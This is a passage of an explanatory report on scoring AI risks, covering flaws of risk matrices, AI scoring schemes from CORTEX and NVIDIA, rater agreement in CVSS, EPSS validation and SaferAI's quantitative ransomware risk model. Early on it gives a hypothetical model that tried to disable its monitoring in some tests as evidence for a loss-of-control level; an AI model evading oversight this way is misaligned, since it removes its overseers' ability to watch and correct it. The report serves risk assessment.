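Cox advised people to use matrices with caution and explain the judgements embedded in them, not to abandon them. Talbot (2018), who writes on risk management, defends matrices as a way to prompt discussion and bring some consistency to priorities, and considers the discussion sometimes more useful than the rating. He argues that many readers mistake Cox's paper for a condemnation, and that the paper's only table of consequences is a poor example of how to define them. Better definitions would reduce disagreement about which level applies, but they would not prevent range compression or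 reversals, since the bands that misranked risks A and B already have exact limits.

A stronger defence of an ordinal scale is that some evidence supports a level but no number. Ziosi and colleagues point out that relevant historical data is missing for loss of control over an AI system. A company could still record that its model tried to disable its monitoring in 3 of 200 tests, and assign the level whose anchor describes that result. A yearly probability would only add a guess. Cox's results hardly apply to such a scale, because it has one axis, has an action attached to each level, and isn't used to rank expected losses.

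### What the oil industry's matrices show

A 2013 study by Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel, summarised by the Society of Petroleum Engineers, examined risk matrices in the oil and gas industry. The researchers searched a database of engineering papers and narrowed 527 results to 30 papers that both recommended a matrix and demonstrated one. Most of the matrices they examined were coloured inconsistently, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones. In one typical matrix, the top band started at $20 million, so a loss of that size fell in the same band as a $50 billion loss on the scale of BP's Macondo blowout.

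The study also found that rankings can depend on which way the numbers run. In 25 of the papers a higher number meant a greater risk, and in the other five a lower number did. For example, in the bands above, a risk with likelihood 1 and loss 5 scores 5, and one with likelihood 2 and loss 3 scores 6, so the second ranks as the greater risk. If the scales are reversed so that 1 is the worst level and 5 the mildest, the same judgments give scores of 5 × 1 = 5 and 4 × 3 = 12. Lower scores now mean greater risk, so the first ranks as the greater risk.

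Small changes to the band limits could also cause large changes in the ranking. The researchers wanted to measure how much the scores distorted the underlying quantities, but none of the 30 papers included enough numerical data to do so.

*The risk of using risk matrices* (2013), a master's thesis that reviews 30 papers from the same industry, concludes that these problems are inherent in the structure of matrices and recommends methods from decision analysis instead. According to Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix*, some practitioners told Bratvold that matrices were good communication tools despite their flaws, and he replied that using them meant "having the wrong conversation".

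The researchers found no published scientific study showing that matrices improve decisions. They put the burden of proof on those who recommend matrices, which seems fair for a method so widely described as best practice. However, they demonstrated the reversals on paper, which doesn't show how often such reversals have led companies to worse decisions.

Krisper lists 24 problems, from choosing the factors to acting on the result, and several concern uncertainty. If an assessor thinks a likelihood is between 5% and 20%, the bands force a choice between level 3 and level 4. With a loss at level 4, the score is either 12 or 16, and neither shows that the assessor was unsure. A small change near a boundary has a larger proportional effect at the bottom of the scale, where moving from level 2 to level 1 halves the product.

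He concludes that assessors should avoid matrices altogether and estimate ranges or probability distributions. His research group was developing a tool for this, so he is not neutral, but the arithmetic is easy to check. He concedes that numerical methods, like matrices, can omit an important factor, and that with either, years may pass before anyone learns whether an assessment was right.

### Multiplied levels in AI scoring

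Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, propose a scoring scheme for 29 kinds of weakness in AI systems, including leaks of personal data and discriminatory outcomes. They rate likelihood from 0 to 5 according to how often each weakness appears in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 1,200 reports. They rate impact from 1 to 5, multiply the two, and put the product through a formula:

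U = 1 − e^(−k × L × I)

Here L is likelihood, I is impact and k sets the steepness of the curve. The published scores fit k = 3 if the product L × I is first divided by its maximum of 25. A product of 20 then becomes 0.909.

The formula ranks combinations in the same order as a plain product, so any reversal remains, even though the formula looks more rigorous. Its curve also flattens towards the top, which makes the most dangerous combinations stand out less, the opposite of what Muhammad and colleagues want. Raising the product from 0 to 5 adds 0.451 to U, while raising it from 20 to 25 adds only 0.041.

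The final score gives U a weight of 35% and adds five other ratings, such as the sensitivity of the setting and the strength of oversight. In the main worked example, these five ratings are identical for all 29 weaknesses and add 0.4375 to each score. The scores therefore range from 0.438 to 0.770, which makes the weaknesses look more alike than their products do.

"Feedback loop abuse" ranks lowest, with an impact of 4 but a likelihood of 0, although the database contains three incidents of it. Krisper warns against using zero this way because multiplying by it makes the score zero regardless of the other ratings.

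CORTEX also includes a simulation that varies each likelihood and impact rating by up to 10% over 10,000 runs. A likelihood of 4 can then be anything from 3.6 to 4.4. This produces a range of scores, but nobody has shown that the true frequency is uncertain by a corresponding amount, or what a likelihood of 3.6 would mean. The incident counts are more useful because other people can check them, even though they include only reported incidents.

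The chipmaker NVIDIA also multiplies ratings. Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, set out the company's method, which scores each hazard from 1 to 64:

Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

The formula combines duration and speed to measure severity. It leaves out the size of the harm, so a sudden and permanent loss of $1,000 gets the same severity rating as one of $1 billion. The company's template gives a disinformation hazard a score of 49, which is impossible under its own table of ratings because the highest possible score is 64 and the next is 48.

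Reviewers in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) could not tell how NVIDIA determines the rating for each component. Simkin and colleagues put little weight on individual scores and consider relative levels across models and risk types far more valuable. But comparing those levels still requires knowing how the assessor chose the ratings.

### Lookup rules and logarithmic bands

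An assessor can avoid arithmetic on levels by writing down the result for each combination in advance. NVIDIA does this in an earlier stage of its process. It rates a model from 1 to 5 on intended use, capabilities and autonomy, and the highest of the three ratings becomes the overall level. A text generator for retail would rate no higher than 2 for use and capabilities, but if it acted as an autonomous agent without user approval, its overall level would be 5. At level 5, an independent committee must approve a detailed risk assessment, and at level 4, a business unit leader must approve one. At levels 1 and 2, engineers only document their test results.

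This rule is easy to apply and ties each level to an action. But it assumes that a 5 for autonomy is as serious as a 5 for capabilities, and it treats a model with one 5 the same as a model with three 5s.

A lookup table for the two sets of bands can start from the range of expected losses each cell allows. In the table below, a cell is green if no risk in it can have an expected loss above $1 million a year, red if every risk in it has an expected loss of at least $10 million a year, and yellow otherwise.

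| | Loss 1 | Loss 2 | Loss 3 | Loss 4 | Loss 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood 5 | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Red | Red |
| Likelihood 4 | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Red | Red |
| Likelihood 3 | Green | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Red |
| Likelihood 2 | Green | Green | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
| Likelihood 1 | Green | Green | Green | Green | Yellow |

A company might release a model with a green risk and review it once a year, require a named executive to approve a model with a yellow risk, and hold back a model with a red risk until it has better safeguards. The table meets Cox's conditions of weak consistency and betweenness, so no red risk is smaller than a green one.

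The middle of the matrix is less reliable. Risk A is yellow and risk B is red, so B still gets the stronger response even though it is the lesser risk. The company could colour A's cell red too, so that the two risks tie, but it would then also hold back a model over a 1.5% chance of losing $110 million, an expected loss of only $1.65 million.

No single colour suits the bottom right cell, because its risks have very different expected losses. It includes both a 0.05% chance of losing $1 trillion (an expected loss of $500 million) and a one-in-a-billion chance of losing $2 billion (an expected loss of $2). A company worried about catastrophe should give that cell its own rule, such as requiring a separate written assessment.

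Unlike many lookup tables, this one follows a rule that a reader can check. John Holt of the University of Greenwich and his co-authors observe that people usually fill in such tables cell by cell, which makes it hard to state a single principle for the whole table. Anyone who publishes a lookup table should therefore also publish the reason for each cell's value.

Another fix is to use logarithmic bands, each a fixed multiple of the one before. These separate small likelihoods that equal steps would group together. They also make it reasonable to add levels instead of multiplying them, because going up one level on either scale multiplies the expected loss by about the same factor. For instance, likelihood 2 with loss 4 and likelihood 3 with loss 3 both cover expected losses from $100,000 to $10 million. Their products are 8 and 9, but their sums are both 6. The car safety standard ISO 26262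 adds its levels this way.

If every band spanned exactly a factor of ten, a risk whose sum was two points higher would always be at least as large. A one-point lead would not guarantee this, as risks A and B show, and two risks with the same sum could differ almost a hundredfold. Even the two-point rule can fail for the bands at the ends, because a likelihood cannot exceed 100% and the top loss band has no upper limit. Narrower bands would reduce these errors, but an assessor who can choose reliably between 20 of them could probably give a numerical range instead.

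Meteorologists and others who issue public warnings face the same difficulty. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) proposes deriving the warning level from a probabilistic forecast of the hazard's severity, so that forecasters can check their warnings against events. The public would still see the familiar coloured grid, but the method requires estimating probabilities, which many AI assessors adopted levels to avoid doing.

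Even a perfect ranking is not always enough for a company to decide what to do. Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard-Ranking Systems?*, shows that working down a priority list can fail to give the best set of safeguards when their effects are correlated. In the ransomware example, the top two safeguards might be filters that block the same phishing requests. Buying both would achieve little more than buying one, and the company might do better to pair one filter with a lower-ranked safeguard that stops different attacks. It has to compare combinations of safeguards to find out.

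## Testing an ordinal scale

A finished scale can fail in three ways. Two assessors may assign different levels to the same evidence, readers may misunderstand the levels, or risks at higher levels may turn out no worse than risks at lower ones. Before it publishes anything, a company can use past cases to check whether its assessors agree. Checking levels against outcomes takes much longer and may be impossible for the worst AI risks.

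### Measuring agreement between raters

Suppose two assessors independently rate 20 risk scenarios as low, medium or high, and give the same level to 14 of them, or 70%. Each assessor rates 80% of the scenarios medium, 10% low and 10% high, so they would agree on about 66% of them on average even if they assigned those levels at random.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

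κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the assessors assigned ratings at random, both would choose medium for 64% of scenarios (0.8 × 0.8), low for 1% and high for 1%, so chance agreement is 66%. Kappa is then (0.70 − 0.66) / (1 − 0.66), or about 0.12. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance, so these two assessors agreed barely more often than they would by chance.

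A low kappa can result from the choice of scenarios as well as from the assessors. If both assessors had used each level a third of the time, chance agreement would be 33%, and the same 70% would give a kappa of 0.55. When nearly every scenario is medium, assessors have few opportunities to show that they can tell the levels apart, so the test set should include some clear lows and highs. It should also have more than 20 scenarios. By the usual approximation, the standard error of kappa in this example is about 0.3, so true agreement could be anywhere from worse than chance to fairly good. Reducing that error to 0.1 would take about 180 scenarios.

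Ordinary kappa counts a disagreement between low and high the same as one between low and medium. Weighted kappa, which Cohen added in 1968, gives each disagreement a penalty that grows with the distance between the two levels:

weighted κ = 1 − (average observed penalty / average penalty expected by chance)

With a penalty of 1 for levels one step apart and 2 for levels two steps apart, the average penalty expected by chance is 0.36 per scenario. The result now depends on how the six disagreements are distributed.

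| The six disagreements | Average penalty | Kappa | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| All one step apart | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Four one step apart, two between low and high | 0.40 | 0.12 | −0.11 |

Squaring the penalties, a common alternative, changes the last column to 0.25 and −0.50. An ordinal scale gives no reason to prefer either version, because both assume distances between levels that the scale doesn't define. A company could instead base the penalties on its own decisions. If low and medium both lead to release and high leads to a delay, a disagreement between medium and high would get a much larger penalty than one between low and medium.

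### How consistently people use CVSS

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is a widely used scale for software vulnerabilities, flaws that attackers can exploit. A rater chooses a value for each of eight metrics, such as whether an attacker can exploit the flaw over a network. A formula converts these values into a score from 0 to 10, which is grouped into levels: low up to 3.9, medium up to 6.9, high up to 8.9 and critical from 9.0. CVSS comes with published definitions and worked examples, and it has thousands of experienced users, so one might expect different raters to give similar scores.

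Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, tested this with 196 people who used CVSS at work and had an average of 6.5 years' experience with it. Each rated four vulnerabilities from a set of eight. One was a stored cross-site scripting flaw, which lets an attacker plant malicious code on a web page so that it runs whenever someone visits. Participants disagreed about whether the attack needs a user to do something, with 58% saying yes and the rest saying no. In the official examples, visiting the page counts as doing something.

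The worst metric was "scope", which records whether a flaw in one component lets an attacker affect others outside its security boundary. For all five vulnerabilities the researchers checked, around 60% of participants chose "unchanged" and 40% chose "changed". One participant wrote that asking ten people about scope would give "10 coin tosses".

The researchers measured agreement with Finn's coefficient instead of kappa. Finn's coefficient compares the spread of the ratings with the spread expected from random guessing and, like weighted kappa, depends on the distances between levels. For a flaw in Adobe Acrobat, participants split about 60 to 40 between "local" and "network" attacks, and the coefficient was 0.21, which the researchers class as poor. For a flaw that let attackers intercept traffic, about 60% chose "network" and nearly 30% "adjacent network", and the coefficient was 0.75.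 These similar splits gave different coefficients because "adjacent network" is next to "network" on the scale, while "local" is two steps away.

Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of the same vulnerabilities again, mixed with two that were new to them. Of these 59, 68% changed the severity level of at least one of the repeated vulnerabilities. Of the 118 repeat ratings, 51 changed level, 27 upwards and 24 downwards. The changes went about equally in both directions, so they look like noise rather than a sign that participants had become stricter.

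These figures probably overstate the disagreement in everyday use. The researchers deliberately picked metrics that experts had described as problematic. They chose each of the four vulnerabilities in the repeat survey because its first ratings had been less consistent than those of a similar vulnerability or because it was unclear whether CVSS applied to it. But the vulnerabilities were common types, and most participants said they often rated similar ones.

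More experienced users did no better, but people who consulted the official documents while rating did. About 30% of participants had never read them. These results suggest that a company should show assessors the anchors while they choose a level, and should not expect seniority to make up for a vague anchor. One participant admitted to choosing a value arbitrarily to force a low score. An AI company's assessors might be tempted to do the same when a high score would delay a release, so at least one rater should not know what the score will trigger.

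CVSS users rate software flaws, so their results don't measure how much assessors disagree about AI risks. A developer could measure this by running the same kind of study. Its assessors would separately rate the evidence from past models, with the names removed, and then rate it again some months later.

Using language models as raters would make such studies cheaper, but early results on software flaws are discouraging. *FORGE* (2026) cites an evaluation in which language models tried to reproduce experts' judgements in SSVC, a decision tree that sorts vulnerabilities by how urgently someone should act. The models consistently over-predicted and agreed poorly with the experts. Agreement between two copies of the same model would also be weak evidence that their ratings are correct, because both copies would tend to make the same mistakes. Human raters with the same training have this problem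 too, though to a lesser degree. High agreement shows that raters apply a scale in the same way, but they may all be wrong.

### Whether readers understand the levels

The UK government's National Risk Register places the main threats to the country on a matrix with five bands for the likelihood of a reasonable worst case: under 0.2%, 0.2% to 1%, 1% to 5%, 5% to 25%, and over 25%. Each boundary is about five times the one before, but the 2017 edition labelled the bands 1 to 5, which made them look evenly spaced.

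*How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised online experiments on this design, with 2,699 people in total. Participants saw two invented flood risks, either on a matrix or in a short paragraph, and answered questions about them. Most could read off a single risk correctly. Comparing risks was harder, for example identifying which of two had fallen more in likelihood. A fall from the 5–25% band to the 1–5% band removes far more probability than a fall from the 1–5% band to the next one down, although each is a move of one row.

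In the first experiment, people who saw the standard matrix got an average of 7.6 of these 18 comparisons right. People who read the text averaged 7.2, a difference small enough to be due to chance. People who saw a matrix whose cells grew larger towards the top right averaged 7.75, slightly better than those who read the text.

In the second experiment, the researchers replaced the labels 1 to 5 with 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 for half of the participants. The average score rose from 7.6 to 10.4. The researchers had told everyone that each level was five times the previous one, so the participants with the old labels had the same information but failed to use it. The improvement remained when the researchers left out questions that people could answer by reading the new labels. It also appeared among people who saw only text, which suggests that the numbers mattered more than the grid.

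A company could label its AI risk levels with numbers that show the ratios between them if each level begins at a known multiple of the one below. In the ransomware scale, moderate, high and critical begin at $1 million, $10 million and $100 million, so the labels could be 1, 10 and 100. Such labels would mislead readers if the levels had no numerical ranges, because readers would see ratios that nobody had estimated.

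Even with the better labels, people got more than 40% of the comparisons wrong. They were members of the public answering questions about imaginary floods, and a regulator would presumably take more care. But experts can misread scales too. Sutherland and colleagues cite a survey of professional ecologists in which 93% correctly interpreted graphs with ordinary scales, but only 56% correctly interpreted graphs with logarithmic scales.

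Colours can mislead experts too. The Winton Centre, the Cambridge research group behind the experiments, reports that people preferred actions that moved a risk into a cell of a different colour, and that highly numerate people showed this bias most. In the ransomware example, a filter that cut the added loss from $12 million to $9 million a year would move the score from high to moderate. A second filter that cut it from $90 million to $15 million would leave the score at high. Readers who look at the colours would probably choose the first filter, even though the second would prevent 25 times as much damage.

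### Words with and without ranges

Verbal levels such as "unlikely" cause a related problem. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives its terms fixed meanings. For example, "very likely" means a probability above 90%, and "very unlikely" means one below 10%. In a 2009 experiment on this problem, the psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por asked volunteers to read sentences from IPCC reports and state the probability they thought each conveyed.

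Readers tended to interpret the IPCC's terms as closer to 50% than intended, taking "very likely" to mean a lower probability and "very unlikely" a higher one. Access to the IPCC's table of definitions did not solve this. Readers did better when the sentence gave the range next to the word, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". In 2014 the group reported the same benefit from including ranges in a much larger study covering 24 countries.

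A shift towards 50% could be a large relative error for catastrophic AI risks. If a company uses "very low" for probabilities below 0.1% a year and a reader understands it as 5%, the reader's figure is at least 50 times too high. Another reader might assume the company has ruled the risk out. A definition in an appendix is unlikely to help either reader, so the range should appear beside the word every time. If a level has no range, its anchor can go there instead, for example "level 2: 3 to 9 more students succeed".

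A company can test its scorecard cheaply by showing it to people outside the project and asking what loss or probability they think each level represents. It should also ask them to choose between two safeguards, since people who can recite the definitions may still compare risks badly.

### Comparing levels with outcomes

Cybersecurity is an unusually good field for checking whether higher levels go with worse outcomes, because it has hundreds of thousands of catalogued vulnerabilities and records of which ones attackers have used. It also has an alternative to CVSS, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which uses machine learning to estimate the probability that attackers will exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days. EPSS scores change daily.

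The usual comparison between them uses three measures. Effort is the share of all vulnerabilities that a rule selects for fixing. Coverage is the share of exploited vulnerabilities that the rule selects, and efficiency is the share of selected vulnerabilities that attackers exploit. The figures below come from *Introducing EPSS v4*, published with the March 2025 version by Empirical Security, the company that supports the system's development.

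| Rule | Effort | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix everything with a CVSS score of 7 or above | 50.7% | 74.6% | About 6% |
| Fix everything above an EPSS threshold with similar coverage | 6% | About 75% | 47% |

CVSS passes a weak version of the outcome test. The CVSS rule catches three quarters of the exploited vulnerabilities, while a rule that selected half of all vulnerabilities at random would catch about half of them. Attackers were therefore nearly three times as likely to exploit a vulnerability scored 7 or above as one scored lower. The same calculation gives a ratio of roughly 45 for the EPSS rule.

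A marketing page from Empirical Security gives an efficiency of 9.5% for CVSS scores of 9 or above. Its data may differ from the table's, but the figure fits the expected pattern, in which attackers exploit a larger share of critical vulnerabilities than of high and critical ones combined.

Version 5 of EPSS followed in June 2026. According to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*, version 5 scored 0.633 on a measure of how well it ranks exploited vulnerabilities above others, compared with 0.514 for version 4. Random guessing would score about 0.025, and a perfect ranking would score 1. The company did not give new figures for coverage or efficiency.

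All of these numbers come from a developer assessing its own system. In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) independently compared the two systems, allowing each to select only 5% of newly published vulnerabilities. They used the scores available 30 days after publication, so neither system could benefit from hindsight. They counted how many of each system's selections the US cybersecurity agency CISA added to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities over the next 180 days.

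| Published | Selected by each system | Later listed by CISA | Caught by CVSS | Caught by EPSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 March to December 2025 | 1,919 of 38,368 | 40 | 5 | 16 |
| January to March 2026 | 758 of 15,141 | 11 | 4 | 3 |

The CVSS results depend heavily on how one breaks ties. In the 2025 group, 3,743 vulnerabilities had a score of 9.8, but only 1,678 of the 1,919 places were available to them. Martinuz and Ceravolo filled those places in order of publication date. The choice most favorable to CVSS would have raised its total from 5 to 9, still well below 16. For early 2026, other choices could have given CVSS anything from 1 to 5, so the results don't show which system did better in that period.

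An AI scorecard with four levels would have far more ties than CVSS, which has 101 possible scores. If a company rates 20 risks critical but can investigate only five, it needs another rule for choosing the five. It should state that rule, since the rule may matter more than the ratings.

EPSS also has weaknesses, and more than half of the vulnerabilities that CISA later listed were on neither system's list. In *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025) applied four scoring systems to 600 Microsoft vulnerabilities and found that the systems agreed very little. They also found that fewer than 20% of the vulnerabilities that CISA later listed had ever scored above 50% on EPSS before being listed, and concluded that EPSS rarely predicted exploitation.

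That conclusion goes too far, because well-calibrated forecasts of rare events are mostly low. If 1,000 vulnerabilities each have a 5% chance of exploitation, attackers will exploit about 50 of them, none of which will have had a score above 50%. The same study, *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues, 2026), reports a more worrying result, that over 22% of the vulnerabilities had no EPSS score before exploitation.

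### Severity and probability are different questions

CVSS is bound to look worse than EPSS in these comparisons, because the outcome is exploitation and only EPSS is designed to predict it. CVSS rates a flaw's technical severity, and FIRST, the organisation that maintains both systems, warns against using it as a measure of risk. Hellsten and colleagues describe an earlier analysis of roughly 132,000 CVSS scores and 270,000 EPSS records that found no clear correlation between the two. The lack of correlation doesn't show that either is wrong, since a severe flaw may be in software that few attackers care about.

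A fair test of CVSS as a severity scale would check whether, among vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited, those with higher scores caused more damage. The comparison with EPSS instead tests CVSS as a way to decide what to fix first, which is how 59% of participants in the survey by Wunder and colleagues used it.

Probability alone is not enough either. Hellsten and colleagues point out that flaws in power substation equipment get very low EPSS scores because criminals can't easily make money from them. An organisation that ranked its work by EPSS would leave those flaws until last, even though attackers cut off electricity in Ukraine in 2015. Catastrophic AI risks are more like flaws in a substation than flaws in a typical office computer, so a scorecard that reported only their likelihood would also leave out how much harm they could do.

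### Why catastrophes leave no such record

The EPSS developers see attackers exploit around 12,000 different vulnerabilities every month, and they learn within 30 days whether a forecast was right. Nobody has comparable data for engineered pandemics or loss of control over an AI system. There are also far fewer frontier models than vulnerabilities, and companies replace the models within months.

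Suppose a scale is correct, and a "critical" model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year while a "low" one has a 0.01% chance. If 50 models at each level are used for a year, there is a 61% chance that no critical model causes a catastrophe and a 99.5% chance that no low one does. The most likely record is therefore no catastrophes at either level, and that would also be the most likely record if the company had swapped the two labels.

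Safeguards make the record even harder to interpret. A company that rates a model critical will usually restrict it, and if the restrictions work, models rated critical may cause no more harm than models rated low. The record alone would not show whether the ratings were too high or the restrictions had prevented the harm.

Outcomes can still help test the scale for smaller and more frequent harms. In the ransomware example, 150 attacks succeed each year before mitigation. That is enough to show within a few years whether models rated high contribute to more losses than models rated moderate, provided investigators can establish which model the attackers used, which they often can't. An assessor can get an earlier answer by comparing the levels with a more realistic test. If students do better on the copied company network with a level 3 model than with a level 2 model, professional testers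 should also get further with the level 3 model against a defended network. Agreement with either the losses or the realistic test would support the ransomware scale over the range of harm observed so far, but extending it to a catastrophe would still rest on argument.

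## Building a numerical risk estimate

An assessor can assign a level from a single test result. A figure such as $20 million a year takes more work, because it depends on how many attackers there are, how often they succeed and how much damage they do, and someone has to estimate each of these. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a way to do this for AI. They work at SaferAI, the non-profit behind the review of company frameworks described earlier. Their method has six steps:

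1. Choose the scenarios.
2. Split each scenario into risk factors, the quantities that together determine the size of the risk.
3. Estimate the baseline risk.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI system can do, such as benchmark scores.
5. Ask experts how each risk factor would change at each indicator result.
6. Combine the answers into an estimate of the total risk and its uncertainty.

### Scenarios and risk factors

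SaferAI describes a scenario by its attacker, its target and the type of attack. Existing lists of each give 560 combinations in cybersecurity alone, far too many to model. The team favours combinations that were common in the past. It drops near duplicates, implausible combinations such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded defence networks, and scenarios in which it expects AI to make little difference. This selection leans towards familiar attacks. SaferAI thinks that may be justified when looking only twelve months ahead, but the selected scenarios leave out kinds of attack that nobody has tried.

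Each misuse scenario then has four risk factors:

expected loss a year = actors × attempts per actor × probability of success × damage per success

The number of actors and the number of attempts are estimated separately because AI could change them for different reasons. It might lead more people to commit crimes, and it might let existing criminals work faster.

The probability of success usually has to be split further. SaferAI uses MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups hackers' methods under 14 tactics, including initial access (getting into a network) and lateral movement (spreading from one machine to others). Experts estimate the chance of success at each relevant tactic, assuming that the attacker succeeded at the one before. Suppose ransomware criminals get into 20% of the networks they try, spread through half of those, and lock the files in half of the networks they spread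 through. The whole attack then succeeds 5% of the time (20% × 50% × 50%). If a model raised the first figure to 25% and the second to 64%, the total would rise to 8%.

This arithmetic is sensitive to double counting. If the experts had already allowed for antivirus software when they estimated those three steps, a fourth step called "avoid detection" with a 50% chance of success would wrongly halve the estimated risk. SaferAI therefore leaves out steps whose failure another step already covers, or sets their probability to 100%.

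Splitting an attack into smaller steps makes each step easier to estimate and to match with a specific test. But a written list of steps will leave out some routes into a network that an expert would have allowed for when judging the attack as a whole. Experts may also imagine different methods for the same step, so the product of their estimates may not describe any real attack. Murray and colleagues stop splitting when listing the parts would introduce more error than a single overall judgement.

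### The ransomware example with four factors

The sample row at the start of the report combined actors and attempts into one figure and used $200,000 as the cost of every successful attack. Estimating all four factors separately leaves the baseline loss unchanged but raises the other two. All the figures are invented.

| Situation | Actors | Attempts per actor | Success rate | Damage per success | Loss a year | Added loss |
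|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the model | 100 | 10 | 5% | $200,000 | $10 million | none |
| With the model, before mitigation | 150 | 12 | 8% | $250,000 | $36 million | $26 million |
| With the model, after mitigation | 120 | 11 | 6% | $220,000 | $17.4 million | $7.4 million |

The levels are the same as in the sample row, high before mitigation and moderate after it. But the added loss after mitigation is $7.4 million instead of $5 million, which matters to a company that has to stay below $10 million with a margin for error.

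Because the factors are multiplied, modest changes in several of them can produce a large change in the total. Before mitigation, no factor is more than 60% above its baseline, but the loss is 3.6 times its baseline (1.5 × 1.2 × 1.6 × 1.25). That is a rise of 260%, although the four percentage increases add up to only 155%.

To see which factors matter most, SaferAI uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. When the factors multiply, each factor's share is the logarithm of its own increase divided by the logarithm of the total increase. Here the success rate accounts for 37% of the rise, the number of actors for 32%, damage for 17% and attempts for 14%. A defender with a limited budget might therefore start with measures that make attacks fail or discourage new attackers.

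The first line of the table would normally come from historical attack rates, case studies and reports by police and security firms. SaferAI has a domain expert review every baseline. To test whether these reviews catch mistakes, the team once falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to a reviewer, along with their justifications, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one reviewer and three errors, and a reviewer who sees a finished estimate may still be biased towards it.

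The last line goes beyond what SaferAI has modelled in cybersecurity. Its cyber models assume that attackers have full access to the AI system, either by bypassing its safeguards or by using a modified model that anyone can download. SaferAI suggests that a later version could multiply the risk by the probability that an attacker obtains such access. In the ransomware example, a multiplier of about 0.29 would reduce $26 million to $7.4 million. It wouldn't show that the filter works partly by preventing 30 criminal groups from carrying out attacks. To find that out, an assessor would have to estimate the four factors again with the filter in place.

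### From a benchmark score to a risk factor

Nobody can look up the second line of the table for a new model, because the attacks haven't happened. SaferAI instead starts from a "key risk indicator", a measurement of an AI system's behaviour that gives indirect evidence about a risk factor.

The most direct evidence would come from an uplift study, which compares people's success with and without the model, as the experiment with 40 IT students does. But these studies are expensive, and their results apply only to the model tested. Reports of incidents involving AI are still too scarce to rely on. SaferAI therefore uses benchmarks, standard sets of tasks that testers can run cheaply on every new model. It wants benchmarks that other researchers take seriously, that resemble real attacks and that the best models are still far from completing. The scoring must not depend on another AI system,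 because a change to that system would make old and new scores incomparable.

Two benchmarks met most of these conditions for cybersecurity:

- Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and the time the fastest human team took on each one serves as a measure of difficulty.
- BountyBench has 40 real vulnerabilities for which companies paid rewards. A model has to find, exploit or repair them.

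BountyBench has no reliable measure of difficulty, so SaferAI had a language model rank the tasks in four ways, combined the rankings, and asked a cybersecurity expert to check part of the result. SaferAI then picked five tasks from each benchmark, spread from easy to hard. Each task stands for a level of capability, on the assumption that a model able to solve it can also solve every easier task, though real models sometimes solve a harder task and fail an easier one.

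These tasks are only loosely related to some of the risk factors. Neither benchmark tests social engineering (tricking people into giving access or information), yet SaferAI also used them for its phishing scenario. A company that trained its model on hacking puzzles could therefore raise the estimated losses from phishing even if the model wrote no better emails. Murray and colleagues acknowledge the gap and hope to fill it with other benchmarks.

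### Asking the experts

The experts estimate what each level of capability would mean in the real world. SaferAI names a benchmark task and asks them to suppose that it is the hardest one a model can solve reliably, meaning more than nine times out of ten. They then estimate what the risk factor would be if criminals had full access to that model.

SaferAI collects the answers in a Delphi study, a survey that experts answer before and after a discussion, using a version called IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). In the first round, the experts write down their estimates and reasons alone. They then meet online, where superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) question their reasoning. In the second round, the experts revise their estimates alone, and only these final estimates count. The discussion lets the experts share information, and answering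 separately makes it harder for one confident speaker to decide the result.

For every estimate, an expert gives four answers:

1. the lowest plausible value
2. the highest plausible value
3. a best guess
4. how confident they are that the true value lies between the first two.

Many surveys instead ask for a range that the expert is, say, 90% sure about. People tend to make such ranges too narrow. Letting experts choose the range first and then state their confidence in it is meant to reduce this. In the ransomware example, an expert might say that the success rate with the model is between 3% and 14%, with a best guess of 6%, and that she is 85% confident in the range.

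Collecting these estimates takes a lot of work. SaferAI's model of ransomware attacks on small firms has ten risk factors, each with five levels of capability, so every expert had to make 50 estimates, or 200 answers, in each round. SaferAI skipped probabilities with a baseline of 85% or more, because AI could not raise them much further. Even so, it approached 43 cybersecurity experts to find nine who would take part.

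That is why SaferAI also uses simulated experts. It gave the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 five invented professional profiles and asked for an estimate from each. In the one scenario that both the simulated experts and the humans estimated, their probabilities were close, but the simulated experts often gave much lower estimates for quantities such as the number of actors.

### Fitted distributions

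SaferAI fits a probability distribution to an expert's four answers so that it can use them in calculations. The distribution is a curve over the range of possible values, higher where the true value is more likely to be.

For probabilities, it uses the beta distribution, which stays between 0% and 100% and can be skewed in either direction. The curve fitted to the expert's estimate above peaks at 6%, her best guess, and has about 85% of its area between 3% and 14%. Its mean, which is the figure in the table, is higher, at about 8%, because the range extends further above the peak than below it. Using the best guess instead of the mean would lower the estimated loss from $36 million to $27 million a year.

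Quantities such as actors or dollars have no natural upper limit like 100%. For these SaferAI uses a relative of the beta distribution called PERT, whose mean is

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Here "lowest" and "highest" are the ends of the fitted curve, which may lie outside the expert's stated range if she was not fully confident in it. If the most likely damage per attack is $200,000 and the curve runs from $100,000 to $600,000, the mean is $250,000. The most likely damage is no higher than the average without the model, so the whole increase in the mean comes from the chance of much larger losses.

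### A Bayesian network and Monte Carlo sampling

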